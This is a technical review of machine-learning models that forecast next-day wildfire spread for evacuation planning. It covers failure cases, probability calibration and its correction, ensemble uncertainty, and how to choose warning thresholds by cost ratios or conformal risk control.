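On WSTS+, models predict large fires better than small ones. The correlation between a U-Net's AP and the number of burning cells ranged from 0.30 for the 2021 fires to 0.63 for 2019. On AFSeq, UTAE-AR's AP is higher for fires of 1,000 to 5,000 hectares than for those under 1,000 hectares, but changes little for fires above 5,000 hectares.

The Canadian results show the opposite pattern. In the hardest test, the U-Net's AP was 0.196 for fires of 600 to 5,000 hectares and 0.160 for fires over 20,000 hectares. The likely reason is that Ettahri and colleagues' labels count only newly burned ground, so predicting the many cells of a large fire that keep burning does not raise a model's score.

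Their results by age of fire are more encouraging for evacuation. In a fire's first three days, the U-Net had an AP of 0.213 and found about 30% of newly burning cells. After two weeks, its AP was 0.163 and it found 21%. A model that uses a single day's data can therefore do at least as well early in a fire, when people may not yet have left, as later.

### Extreme fires

For evacuation, the extreme fires are those that spread unusually far in a day. These aren't always the largest, because a large fire can grow slowly for weeks while a much smaller one can reach a town in an afternoon. A model has few of these fast fires to learn from. Even large fires are rare. In one study of Eurasian drylands that the AFSeq team cites, only 2.2% of fires exceeded 10,000 hectares. A fire that large may do most of its growing on a few days, so a dataset of thousands of daily maps can still contain few examples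 of very fast spread.

In Canada's 2023 season, the U-Net found 24% of the newly burning cells in the two held-out regions. Its AP there was 0.169, compared with 0.272 for 2018, even though training included 2023 fires from other regions.

**Ember-driven jumps** cause some of the clearest failures. *Improved Wildfire Spread Prediction with Time-Series Data and the WSTS+ Benchmark* examines the ten best and ten worst predictions for each test year. The best had an average precision (AP) above 0.9 and were mostly for large, compact fires that stayed in the same area. The worst had an AP of about 0.001, roughly what guessing would achieve. They were for fires that covered only a few cells, had not been burning the day before, or had moved well away from the previous day's position. Almost all the cells flagged in these cases were false positives. Officials following such a map would warn people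 around the old fire but miss those where the embers had landed. AFSeq's worst cases also involve scattered or newly active patches.

Wind-driven runs carry a fire far beyond the cells next to it. On DailyWildfireCAN, a version of UTAE that received only the fire's history and the weather had an F1 of 0.370 within 90 m of the existing burn, but 0.052 beyond 360 m. Every other single group of inputs, including terrain and land cover, gave a higher F1 at that distance. Wind should matter most on long runs, so the low score is probably due to the coarse weather data.

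These models largely cannot represent **fire moving from house to house**. Their inputs describe vegetation, terrain and weather, and some include population or a general index of human influence, but none include roof materials or the spacing between houses. A dense suburb with little vegetation can therefore look like ground with little to burn, so a model trained mainly on wildland fires could underestimate the danger there. None of the three benchmarks scores built-up areas separately, so their results do not show how often this happens.

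They do not report scores by daily growth either. The closest available breakdown is in work by Kumar, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Studying the Impact of Stochasticity on the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks*. They rebuilt Huot and colleagues' network and grouped 1,689 test samples by how much today's fire overlapped with tomorrow's, as measured by the Dice coefficient. Four of their ten groups show the trend:

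| Overlap | Samples | Precision | Recall | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 116 | 42% | 52% | 0.547 |
| 0.3–0.4 | 142 | 29% | 35% | 0.378 |
| 0.1–0.2 | 150 | 22% | 16% | 0.251 |
| Below 0.1 | 836 | 2% | 2% | 0.038 |

In the half of the samples where today's and tomorrow's fire masks barely overlapped, the network found almost none of tomorrow's fire. The overall recall of 40% doesn't show this because it pools the cells from all the samples.

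Low overlap, however, is an unreliable sign of fast growth, because it also occurs when a fire nearly goes out or a satellite misses part of it. Conversely, a fire that triples in a day from 10 cells to 30, while the first 10 keep burning, has an overlap of 2 × 10/(10 + 30), or 0.5, which puts it among the easier cases. A more useful test for evacuation would group the samples by the number of newly burning cells and their distance from the old fire.

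### The limit set by chance

Some misses would happen even with a perfect model. An ember may land on a dry roof or on the wet lawn beside it, and that can determine whether a street burns. Each fire happens only once, so the record contains only one of the outcomes that were possible under the same conditions.

Suppose 100 cells each have a 30% chance of burning, and a model correctly gives every one of them 0.3. About 30 will burn, but the available information doesn't show which. A threshold of 0.5 flags none, so recall is zero. A threshold of 0.3 flags all of them, with a precision of about 30%. The AP is also about 0.30, and no model with the same information could be expected to do better.

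Kumar and colleagues studied this effect with simulated fires. In their forest of 64 by 64 cells, a tree that receives enough heat ignites with a set probability. At 100%, every run from the same starting point is identical. At lower settings the runs differ, and outcomes varied most at 80%. Below that, more of the fires died out early. The researchers ran each case 1,000 times and counted how often each cell burned. This gave them the true burn probabilities, which can't be measured for a real fire because it can't be repeated.

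They then trained a ConvLSTM on simulations of many different forests, with only one outcome for each. Its forecasts closely followed the true probabilities, but its precision, recall and AP fell and varied more from run to run as the fires became more random. Those scores alone would have made a model with accurate probabilities look poor.

The Brier score was less sensitive to chance. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for fire and 0 for no fire. For a cell with a true probability *p* and a forecast *q*, its expected value is

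$$(q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The first term is zero only when the forecast equals the true probability. The second comes from chance, and no forecast can reduce it. For a cell with a 30% chance of burning, a forecast of 0.3 has the best (lowest) expected score, 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5 and 0.30 for a forecast of zero. Kumar and colleagues found the Brier score and measures of calibration more reliable than precision, recall or AP when fires were highly random.

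For real fires, the Brier score has the same weakness as accuracy. A map that predicts no fire scores 0.010 when 41 of its 4,096 cells burn, close to a perfect zero. In Kumar and colleagues' real-fire results, the samples with the least overlap had a Brier score of 0.007, better than any other group of more than four samples, although the network found only 2% of their burning cells. The researchers interpret this score as a sign of fewer errors in the network's probabilities, but having fewer burning cells would also produce a low score. Recall, unlike the Brier score, measures whether the flagged area included the fire, which a household also needs to know.

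It is also hard to tell how much of a real fire's behaviour is chance, whereas in the simulation the researchers set the randomness themselves. A sudden run may look random in data with one wind value per day but be quite predictable from hourly measurements on a nearby ridge. Low scores on fast-moving fires therefore do not prove that those fires are unpredictable, and better data could still improve the forecasts.

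## Whether the stated probabilities can be believed

An official who decides to warn every neighbourhood with at least a 10% chance of fire needs 10% to mean 10%. A forecast with this property is calibrated: among all the cells with a stated probability of 10%, about 10% burn. For any stated probability *q*,

$$P(\text{cell burns} \mid \text{stated probability} = q) = q.$$

Average precision, the main score on most next-day benchmarks, cannot detect poor calibration because it depends only on how the cells rank by predicted probability. Dividing every probability on a map by ten leaves the score unchanged. Ettahri and colleagues also report precision and recall at a threshold of 0.5, but neither measures whether about 10% of the cells given a 10% probability burned.

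Calibration checks compare forecasts with the satellite record, which has gaps, so a forecast that matches the record perfectly can still understate the true risk.

### Measuring calibration

A reliability diagram is the most direct check. It groups cells by stated probability and plots the share of each group that burned against the group's average forecast. A calibrated forecast puts every point on the diagonal, and points below the diagonal mean that the forecast was too high. Suppose a model makes these forecasts for 1,000 cells near several fires:

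| Stated probability | Cells | Burned | Share that burned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 24 | 3% |
| 30% | 150 | 30 | 20% |
| 70% | 50 | 20 | 40% |

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between forecast and outcome. With $n_b$ cells in group *b* and *N* cells in all,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\,\text{average forecast}_b - \text{share burned}_b\,\big|.$$

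Across the three groups of cells, the weighted average error is (800 × 0.02 + 150 × 0.10 + 50 × 0.30)/1,000, or 0.046. The error is 30 percentage points in the 50 cells where an official is most likely to act, but the average stays under five points because those cells are only 5% of the total.

The Brier score and log loss, which is the cross-entropy from training averaged over all cells, need no groups. For forecasts $q_i$ and outcomes $y_i$,

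$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (q_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log q_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-q_i)\,\big].$$

Lower is better for both the Brier score and log loss. The example model scores 0.066 and 0.234, only slightly better than the 0.069 and 0.264 obtained by forecasting 7.4%, the overall share that burned, for every cell. Replacing the model's forecasts of 5%, 30% and 70% with the observed rates of 3%, 20% and 40% would improve its scores to 0.059 and 0.217.

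Log loss penalizes a model more heavily than the Brier score does for nearly ruling out fire in a village that then burns. A burning cell adds at most 1 to the Brier total, however low its forecast probability, but it adds 4.6 to the log-loss total if the forecast was 1% and 6.9 if it was 0.1%.

ECE doesn't measure whether a forecast distinguishes high-risk places from low-risk ones. The forecast of 7.4% everywhere has an ECE of zero, but it doesn't help an official decide which streets to warn first.

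### Why whole-map averages look good

Adding 9,000 distant cells to the example, each with a forecast of zero and no fire, cuts all three scores by a factor of ten. The ECE falls to 0.005, the Brier score to 0.007 and the log loss to 0.023. Yet cells given a 70% chance of burning still burn only 40% of the time.

Published whole-map scores need the same caution. Esparza and colleagues report Brier scores of 0.013 to 0.016 and ECEs of 0.023 to 0.034 across their models on the Next Day Wildfire Spread dataset, where about 1% of cells burn. If the test maps have the same share, a map giving every cell zero probability of burning would score about 0.010 on both measures, better than every model.

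The models are still more useful than a blank map because they rank cells by how likely they are to burn, but their probabilities are probably too high. When only 1% of cells burn, forecasts that are too low can add at most 0.010 to the expected calibration error (ECE), so the rest must come from forecasts that are too high. Esparza and colleagues caution that such averages do not show that a given probability is reliable in a new fire.

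*FireGraphNet* scores only the cells near the fire, which makes the problem easier to see. Of those cells, 1.65% burned, so predicting 1.65% for every cell would give a Brier score of 0.016. The paper's best-calibrated graph model has a worse Brier score, 0.035, and an ECE of 0.093. The U-Net trained on the same cells has a Brier score of 0.239 and an ECE of 0.329, although the two models rank cells about equally well. An agency that chose between them by AP alone could get probabilities that are wrong by 33 percentage points on average.

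### What a weighted loss does to a probability

Much of this overstatement can come from the weight *w* that researchers often give burning cells in training, because the weight changes the probability the network learns to output.

Take a large set of cells in the same situation, of which a share *p* burns. If the network gives each of them the probability *q*, the average weighted cross-entropy is

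$$L(q) = -\big[\,w\,p \log q + (1-p)\log(1-q)\,\big].$$

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero:

$$\frac{wp}{q} = \frac{1-p}{1-q} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q = \frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}.$$

Without a weight (*w* = 1), the network's best output *q* equals the true probability *p*. With a weight, the best output multiplies the true odds of fire by *w*. Of the models in earlier sections, Huot and colleagues' network used a weight of 3, while Gopakumar and Pannozzo used 50 for their U-Net and 964 for UTAE.

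| True risk | Stated with *w* = 3 | Stated with *w* = 50 | Stated with *w* = 964 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 5% | 49% |
| 2% | 6% | 51% | 95% |
| 10% | 25% | 85% | 99.1% |
| 50% | 75% | 98% | 99.9% |

A threshold of 0.5 on such a map corresponds to a true risk of 1/(1 + *w*), which is 25% for the first network, about 2% for the U-Net and about 0.1% for UTAE. The UTAE figure matches the share of all cells that burned in its training years. Such a low threshold helps explain why Gopakumar and Pannozzo's UTAE flagged 16 to 23 times the area that burned.

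If officials announce an 85% chance of fire in places where the true risk is 10%, about nine in ten of those places will have no fire, and their residents may doubt the next warning.

Because the distortion follows a formula, anyone who knows the weight can undo it:

$$p = \frac{q}{q + w(1-q)}.$$

With *w* = 50, a stated 85% corrects to 10%. The calculation requires no retraining or extra data, but it does require unrounded probabilities. With *w* = 964, true risks of 50% and 90% would both appear as 100% on a map that uses whole percentages.

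Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, tested the correction for class weights on 112,120 chest X-rays. They trained versions of a network to detect pneumonia, with pneumonia cases weighted 1, 9 and 99 times as heavily as other cases. Only the version with equal weights was calibrated. The other two overstated the risk by almost exactly the amount the formula predicts, and inverting the formula restored their calibration. A fire model needs its own test, because the formula assumes that the network has come close to minimising its loss.

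The graph models in *FireGraphNet* use focal loss, which also inflates small risks, but in a way that is harder to reverse. With γ = 2 and no class weight, a model minimizes its expected loss on a cell with a true risk of 2% by predicting about 19%.

### Recalibrating on held-out fires

When no formula applies, researchers can learn a correction from fires the model did not train on. The usual methods start from the stated probability, $q$, or its log-odds, $z = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$.

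Platt scaling fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, to the held-out outcomes:

$$p' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}}.$$

It can undo a class weight exactly. The weight adds log *w* to the log-odds, so *a* = 1 and *b* = −log *w* give the same answer as the formula above. For *w* = 50, *b* is −3.9.

Temperature scaling fits a single number *T* and replaces *az* + *b* with *z*/*T*. A *T* above 1 pulls every probability towards 50%, which helps when a network is too confident in both directions. Temperature scaling cannot correct the distortion caused by a class weight, because it leaves a stated 50% unchanged. With *w* = 50, a 2% risk would still come out as about 50%.

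Isotonic regression assumes only that risk never falls as the stated probability rises. It sorts the held-out cells by stated probability and replaces each probability with the share that burned among cells with similar probabilities. If two neighbouring groups of equal size come out in the wrong order, say 10% and then 8%, it merges them at 9%. The resulting curve rises in steps and can take almost any shape, but many burning cells are needed to estimate the height of each step. The steps at high probabilities matter most for evacuation, but they are based on the least data because high probabilities are rare.

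Caplin and colleagues prefer the exact formula where it fits because it requires no further estimation, but it does not fit every model. *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) found that a similar formula failed for random forests trained with most examples of the common class discarded, and recommended learned corrections for them instead.

These methods change the probability assigned to each cell but keep the cells in the same order of risk, apart from ties that isotonic regression creates. A map that flags the 50 riskiest cells therefore flags essentially the same ones before and after, so the methods do not help locate more of the fire.

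The held-out data must also contain the same mix of fire and no fire as the maps that officials will use. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting*, Kondylatos, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2025) predict where fires will start around the Mediterranean, and test calibration on a sample with two non-fires for every fire. The full data have about five fires for every ten million non-fires. If the sample differed from the full data only in that ratio, a stated 50% would correspond to a real chance of about one in a million. Researchers create a milder version of this problem in spread datasets when they crop maps around the fire.

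### When the season changes

A correction learned in one season can be wrong in the next. Suppose cells with a raw probability of 80% burned 20% of the time on the held-out fires, so the corrected map shows 20%. If a severe season then doubles the odds of fire in every cell, the true risk in those cells rises to 33%, but the map still shows 20%.

Each method copes with this differently:

- **The exact formula** stays valid as a correction for the weight, which has not changed. It does nothing about the new season, so the network's own error remains.
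- **Platt scaling** keeps the old offset *b*. If the odds have changed by the same factor everywhere, an analyst can repair it by re-estimating *b* alone from the season's first fires. Doubling the odds adds 0.69.
- **Temperature scaling** has no offset and cannot absorb the change. Its value of *T* also reflects how overconfident the network was on older fires, which may be too little correction for unfamiliar ones.
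- **Isotonic regression** stores the old season's burn rates step by step. It has no single number to adjust, and its top step can never exceed the highest rate in the held-out data.

The change may not affect all fires equally. If grass fires become more dangerous and forest fires do not, a grass cell and a forest cell with the same raw probability now have different risks. A correction based only on the raw probability would still give both cells the same corrected value. Because fire seasons differ so much, a correction fitted to one year should be tested on several others.

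Such a test also needs many fires, because the cells of one fire share the same wind and the same crews. Ten fires may supply 40,000 cells, but a correction fitted to those cells is based on only about ten independent situations.

### Ensembles and what their disagreement means

An ensemble runs several models on the same fire. The average of their probabilities is the forecast, and the spread between them serves as a measure of uncertainty. With *M* models,

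$$\bar{q} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} q_m, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(q_m - \bar{q})^2}.$$

Suppose three models give one cell probabilities of 10%, 30% and 80%, and all give another cell 40%. Both cells average 40%, but the standard deviation is 0.36 for the first and zero for the second. Disagreement between models suggests epistemic uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that more data or a better model could reduce. Where the models agree on 40%, the remaining uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning it comes from chance. When Kondylatos and colleagues extended their forecasts from one day to ten, aleatoric uncertainty grew while epistemic uncertainty stayed about the same, so adding models would have done little to improve the longer forecasts.

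A cell can be unsafe even when models agree that it is unlikely to burn. On the sixteen-cell map, three models might all give D2 a probability of 10% because none has data on embers. The spread between their predictions would be zero, even though the spot fire starts there.

Averaging the predictions of several models also does not fix calibration if every model overstates the risk. Esparza and colleagues' best ensemble had an expected calibration error of 0.0271 and a Brier score of 0.0133. One of its three models did better on its own, with 0.0230 and 0.0130. In their examples, the models disagreed most along the edge of the fire.

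An ensemble also takes longer to run, since three models need three times the computing. Distillation reduces the computing needed for each prediction. Researchers train a single "student" model to reproduce the ensemble's disagreement, using a map of *s* for each training fire. The student can then estimate the map for a new fire in one run.

### The 20 to 60 metre zones

*Spatial Uncertainty Quantification in Wildfire Forecasting for Climate-Resilient Emergency Planning* (Chakravarty, 2025) compares three ways of estimating uncertainty on the WildfireSpreadTS dataset, all using the UTAE network. The first is an ensemble. The second, Monte Carlo dropout, runs a single network 20 times with different random parts switched off. The third, a Bayesian neural network, replaces each weight with a range of plausible values and samples from that range.

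| | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.536 | 0.294 | 0.805 |
| Bayesian network | 0.525 | 0.283 | 0.794 |
| Ensemble | 0.512 | 0.265 | 0.731 |
| 50% for every cell | – | 0.250 | 0.693 |

All three methods score worse than stating 50% for every cell. The study nevertheless concludes that the ensemble has the best calibration, and later work has cited it as evidence that ensembles are well calibrated on this dataset. The training loss could explain much of the poor scoring. Chakravarty used a weighted cross-entropy. If the weight was 964, the value the dataset's released training script sets for UTAE, a cell with the average risk of 0.1% would be given a probability of 49%. Undoing the weight's effect on each member's probabilities before averaging them might have improved the scores with almost no extra computation.

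Chakravarty's main claim is that uncertainty forms zones 20 to 60 m wide around the predicted fire edge, and that emergency planners could use these zones directly as buffers. To measure them, Chakravarty drew a line from the centre of the actual fire to the centre of the area wrongly predicted to burn, and recorded the gap between their edges. The most common gap was about 32 m. This gap measures where the forecast went wrong, and calculating it requires a map of where the fire actually burned the next day, which planners do not have when they make the forecast.

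In *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Wildfire Spread Prediction*, Funk (2026) objects that distances far below the width of a cell are hard to interpret. The cells are 375 m wide, so even a 60 m zone is less than a sixth as wide as a cell.

The figures may reflect a mistake in converting cells to metres. Chakravarty gives one example fire an area of 5.2 acres (2.1 hectares), but a single cell covers 14 hectares. Chakravarty also describes the imagery as Sentinel-2, whose finest cells are 10 m wide, whereas WildfireSpreadTS uses VIIRS. If the conversion assumed 10 m cells, the 32 m gap would be about three cells, or 1.2 km. A planner who relied on the published zones would then extend a warning by only one or two houses, although the error could span several neighbourhoods.

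### How well uncertainty finds the errors

Funk tested whether uncertainty maps pick out the cells where the forecast is wrong, and scored only cells near the fire so that easy cells farther away would not dominate the result. For each year of the WildfireSpreadTS dataset, the ensemble was three UTAE models that Lahrichi and colleagues had trained on the other years. The student model was one of those three, with its weights frozen and a small added layer that learned to predict how much the ensemble's predictions differed.

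Funk first measured the average distance between the predicted and actual fire edges, in both directions. It was about 1.4 km, or nearly four cells. Funk then defined the scoring region as the next day's actual fire and everything within that distance of it.

| Within about 1.4 km of tomorrow's fire | Ensemble | Student | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.161 | 0.163 | – |
| Log loss | 0.512 | 0.520 | – |
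| ROC area for finding errors | 0.558 | 0.629 | 0.5 |
| AP for finding errors | 0.249 | 0.307 | 0.205 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the forecast was wrong in 20.5% of these cells. A yes-or-no map with that error rate would have a Brier score of 0.205, compared with 0.16 for the forecast, so the graded probabilities add information. The forecast's score is about ten times the whole-map figures from Esparza and colleagues, although the datasets differ. Funk also found that both models looked better as the region widened to include more background. The ensemble and the student have similar Brier scores, but this does not show that either is calibrated, because the score also depends on how well a model separates burning cells from the rest.

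The ROC areas are low. When a wrongly forecast cell is paired at random with a correctly forecast one, the ensemble is more uncertain about the wrong one 56% of the time and the student 63% of the time; chance would give 50%. The ensemble's ROC area ranged from 0.527 in 2019 to 0.577 in 2021.

Oddly, the student beats the ensemble it imitates. Funk suggests that the student picks up broader patterns around the fire and loses some fine detail, which fits the finding that the ensemble does better within 750 m. The set-up may also favour the student. Funk scored both uncertainty maps against the errors of one ensemble member, the one the student is built on. Funk also used this ROC area on validation data to choose the student's final version, but did not tune the ensemble's spread in this way.

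The test provides little evidence about false alarms far from any fire, because the region it covers excludes them. That region is also based on the next day's fire mask, so an official cannot draw it in advance.

### Using an uncertainty map

This uncertainty map is too weak to justify removing a neighbourhood from a warning. Many errors occur in cells where the models agree, and residents there would lose their warning on evidence only slightly better than chance.

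Disagreement among models can help officials decide where to look next. Suppose two neighbourhoods both have an average probability of 20%, but three models give 18%, 20% and 22% for the first and 2%, 8% and 50% for the second. The stated risk is the same, so both call for the same precautions while officials wait. But if one aircraft is available, the second neighbourhood is the better place to send it, because a new observation is more likely to change the forecast there. An analyst could also run a simulator for that area first.

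Kondylatos and colleagues propose setting a limit on uncertainty and rejecting forecasts that exceed it. On a fire map, a person should examine any area whose forecast is rejected, because an area left blank could easily be mistaken for a safe one.

### Right on average, wrong for this fire

A model can be calibrated across many forecasts and still misstate the risk from the one fire that threatens a household. Suppose it assigns a 20% chance of burning to each of 200 map cells, 100 near one fire and 100 near another. If five cells burn at the first fire and 35 at the second, the total is 40 of 200, and the model is perfectly calibrated. But people near the second fire faced almost twice the stated risk.

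*FireGraphNet* compares forecast probabilities with what burned in real fires. For the 12 hours after one observation of California's Creek Fire in September 2020, the graph model gave cells near the front an average burn probability of 35%, and 31% of them burned. The U-Net gave them an average of 66%. On Oregon's Bootleg Fire in July 2021, the same type of graph model gave an average of 3%, and 16% burned. It ranked the cells well enough to pick out the eastern flank, where the fire grew, but its average probability was about a fifth of the share that burned. Across the California test fires, the graph model overstated risk on average, so an official who knew only that might have lowered the Bootleg forecast further.

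Researchers can check calibration separately for windy days, young fires, small fires and each region. A model that is well calibrated in every group is more trustworthy for a fire in one of them than a model checked only across all fires, although each group has fewer fires to test on.

On a fire that has burned for several days, an analyst can also check directly whether the probabilities are too high or too low overall. The probabilities on a calibrated map add up to the number of cells expected to burn. On the sixteen-cell map they add up to 4.3, and five cells burned. One day proves little, because neighbouring cells tend to burn or escape together. But if the fire burns twice the predicted number of cells three days in a row, the forecast is probably too low for this fire, and a 10% probability for the next day probably understates the risk. A change in the wind can make that record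 useless overnight, and there is no record on a fire's first day.

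## Choosing the threshold: missed fire against false alarms

If a calibrated map gives a neighbourhood a 10% chance of burning, someone still has to decide whether that is high enough to flag it. The threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss a fire than to raise a false alarm. An agency can calculate the threshold if it can quantify that difference. Otherwise, it may prefer to limit the share of fire it misses and accept however many false alarms result.

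### The cost rule

Let a false positive cost $C_{FP}$ and a false negative cost $C_{FN}$, and suppose for now that correct predictions cost nothing. A cell burns with probability *p*. Flagging it is a mistake only if it does not burn, so the expected cost of flagging is $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$. The expected cost of leaving it unflagged is $p\,C_{FN}$. Flagging is cheaper when

$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} < p\,C_{FN} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}.$$

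Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the general form of this rule for any choice between two classes. Only the ratio of the costs matters. If a miss costs *r* times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + *r*). On the sixteen-cell map it works out as follows:

| Cost of a miss to cost of a false alarm | Threshold | Cells flagged | Burning cells missed | False alarms |
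|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 4 | 2 of 5 | 1 |
| 5 to 1 | 16.7% | 7 | 1 of 5 | 3 |
| 99 to 1 | 1% | 16 | 0 of 5 | 11 |

The common threshold of 0.5 treats a missed fire and a false alarm as equally bad. If a missed fire is treated as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 0.01, or 1%. The model then flags the whole map, because even the safest cell has a 2% chance of burning.

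The rule gives the lowest loss on average, but not necessarily on a particular day. When a missed fire counts five times as much as a false alarm, the rule flags B4, which has a 20% chance of burning. Leaving B4 out has an expected loss of 0.2 × 5 = 1, while flagging it has an expected loss of 0.8. B4 did not burn that day, so a threshold of 30% would have avoided a false alarm without missing any more fire.

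Evacuating has a cost even when the prediction is correct, because a family that leaves before the fire arrives still pays for a motel. Suppose leaving causes a loss *E* whether or not the fire comes, and being caught without a warning causes a loss *L*. If the fire comes with probability *p*, flagging has the lower expected loss when *E* < *pL*, so the threshold is *E*/*L*. The simple formula gives the same answer only if $C_{FN}$ is the extra harm, *L* − *E*. If *L* is 100 times *E*, the ratio of $C_{FN}$ to *E* is 99 to 1 and the threshold is 1%.

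Elkan found a mistake of this kind in the published costs for a well-known set of loan applications. Refusing a loan has the same effect on the bank's cash whether or not the applicant would have repaid it, but the published table gives the two cases different costs.

### Why the rule needs calibrated probabilities

The rule compares the predicted probability of fire with a threshold set by how much worse a missed fire is than a false alarm, so an error in the probability has the same effect as an error in that ratio. Training a network with a class weight of 50 multiplies its predicted odds of fire by 50. An official who applies the 5-to-1 threshold to its predictions will flag every cell with a true risk above 0.4%, which is the right threshold for a ratio of 250 to 1.

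Gaps in the satellite record, by contrast, lower the predicted probabilities, so the rule can miss cells it should flag.

Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and weighing the harm of each kind of error afterwards, rather than adjusting the mix of training examples to reflect it. If a model ranks cases well but its probabilities are inaccurate, Elkan suggests finding by experiment which score corresponds to the desired probability. A fire agency could also run its model on past fires, add up the harm from errors at each threshold, and choose the threshold with the lowest total. Both methods need past fires that resemble the next one.

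### Why a cost per cell is a poor stand-in for lives

A single cost ratio for every cell treats an empty hillside like a village. Oddly, adding population to the formula does not change the threshold. If each of a cell's *N* residents faces the same two costs, *N* cancels out:

$$\frac{N\,c_{FP}}{N\,c_{FP}+N\,c_{FN}} = \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}.$$

A farmhouse with two residents and a village of 400 should therefore have the same threshold, although missing the village does far more harm.

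The threshold should depend on the ratio of the harm from a missed fire to the harm from a false alarm, which differs between people. Campers at the end of a single dirt track have more to lose from a late warning than a household beside a main road. Moving hospital patients is dangerous, which makes both a false alarm and a miss more harmful. Elkan allows the cost of an error to vary between cases and gives the example of credit-card fraud, where approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of the payment. Each place could have its own threshold, but someone would have to estimate both harms for each one.

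Adding up errors cell by cell also does not give the total harm. Cars leaving a neighbourhood that turns out to be safe can fill the only road out of one that burns, so a false alarm can itself cause deaths. A missed cell may do no harm if officials have already cleared its evacuation zone because of other cells. Whether anyone dies in a burning cell depends on who is there, how soon they notice the fire and whether they can get out. An agency that weights a missed cell five times as heavily as a false alarm is therefore not valuing a life at five unnecessary evacuations.

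### Six models at one threshold

Benchmark papers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AP. In September 2026, Gopakumar and Pannozzo published *WildfireSpreadBench* to show how the threshold affects the maps. They trained six models on the 2018 and 2019 fires in WildfireSpreadTS and tested them on the 2021 season. Five are types described earlier. The sixth is a flow-matching model, which turns random noise into a fire map in 50 small steps.

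The table shows their results with all 23 data layers as errors per 100 cells with active fire the next day. The flagged area divided by the area on fire equals recall divided by precision.

| Model, at a threshold of 0.5 | AP | Flagged area ÷ area on fire | Burning cells missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, weighted cross-entropy | 0.529 | 4.2 | 14 | 338 |
| ResNet-18 U-Net | 0.401 | 0.96 | 43 | 38 |
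| ConvLSTM | 0.390 | 1.1 | 40 | 50 |
| Logistic regression | 0.371 | 1.05 | 42 | 47 |
| Flow matching | 0.350 | 0.84 | 61 | 45 |
| UTAE | 0.322 | 23 | 4 | about 2,200 |

With a smaller set of vegetation and fire inputs, the U-Net with the best average precision (AP) flagged 4.8 times as much area as was on fire, and UTAE flagged 16 times as much. The three models that flagged about the right amount of area had APs 24% to 37% below the best U-Net's and missed about two fifths of the burning cells.

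Switching from the ResNet-18 U-Net to the U-Net with the best AP finds 29 more burning cells and adds 300 false alarms. Under the cost rule, that is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 10 times as bad as a false alarm. Switching again to UTAE finds 10 more burning cells and adds about 1,860 false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a miss is more than around 180 times as bad. Gopakumar and Pannozzo cite an earlier argument that predicting too much fire is more tolerable than predicting too little, because officials can revise a false alarm. In their view, predicting 16 to 23 times the area on fire is too much.

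Gopakumar and Pannozzo acknowledge that the comparison does not test the architectures fairly. The two models that flagged far too much area are the two trained with heavy class weights, and a higher threshold would shrink their maps. In one example fire, at a threshold of 0.9, the U-Net with the best AP flagged 2.1 times the area on fire. That threshold is still low for a network with a class weight of 50. Gopakumar and Pannozzo did not choose thresholds on validation data or compare the models with equal areas flagged, and they call doing so the most important next step.

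The evidence is also limited to a single season, 2021, the easiest of the four in the dataset, and to one run of each model with each set of inputs. The researchers developed two of the models, the U-Net with the best AP and the flow-matching model, without a validation set and with the 2021 test scores in view, so these two models' scores are upper bounds. These limits weaken the AP ranking, but not the finding that two models with similar APs can produce very different maps. With the smaller set of inputs, ConvLSTM and UTAE had APs of 0.403 and 0.383, but UTAE flagged about 15 times as much land as ConvLSTM.

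Gopakumar and Pannozzo propose that, in future benchmarks, researchers report AP along with F1, precision and recall at a threshold chosen on a validation year by a stated rule, such as a minimum recall. Researchers would also report the flagged area divided by the area on fire, and the same measures for the persistence baseline. An agency with limited crews and buses could instead fix the size of the area it can evacuate and check which model finds the most fire within an area of that size.

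Choosing a model by its ranking score and setting the threshold later can lead to the wrong model. Xu and colleagues call the resulting loss "selection regret" and measure it as how far the F1 of the model with the best ranking score falls below the best F1 among the candidates. F1 counts missed fire and false alarms equally, but an agency could replace it with a measure that weights the two errors by its own priorities.

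### Setting the threshold by a target miss rate

Conformal risk control lets an agency choose a target miss rate instead of a cost ratio. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed the method for any bounded error measure that never grows as the flagged area grows. The miss rate qualifies, because lowering the threshold cannot remove a burning cell from the flagged area. Applied to whole fires, it works like this:

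1. Choose a target α, such as 10%.
2. Set aside *n* past fires that the model did not train on. These are the calibration fires.
3. For a threshold *t*, calculate each fire's miss rate $L_i(t)$, the share of its burning cells with a predicted probability below *t*.
4. Add up the *n* miss rates, add 1, and divide by *n* + 1.
5. Find the highest threshold for which the result is no more than α, and use it on the next fire.

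In symbols, the threshold is

$$\hat{t} = \sup\left\{\, t : \frac{L_1(t) + \dots + L_n(t) + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha \right\}.$$

The added 1 is the next fire's miss rate, assuming the map misses all of it. This makes the method cautious when there are few calibration fires. With 19 fires and a 10% target, the miss rates can add up to at most 1, an average of 5.3%. With 999 fires, the average can be 9.9%. With fewer than nine, the added 1 alone pushes the result over the target, so the method flags the whole map. A 5% target needs at least 19 fires to avoid this.

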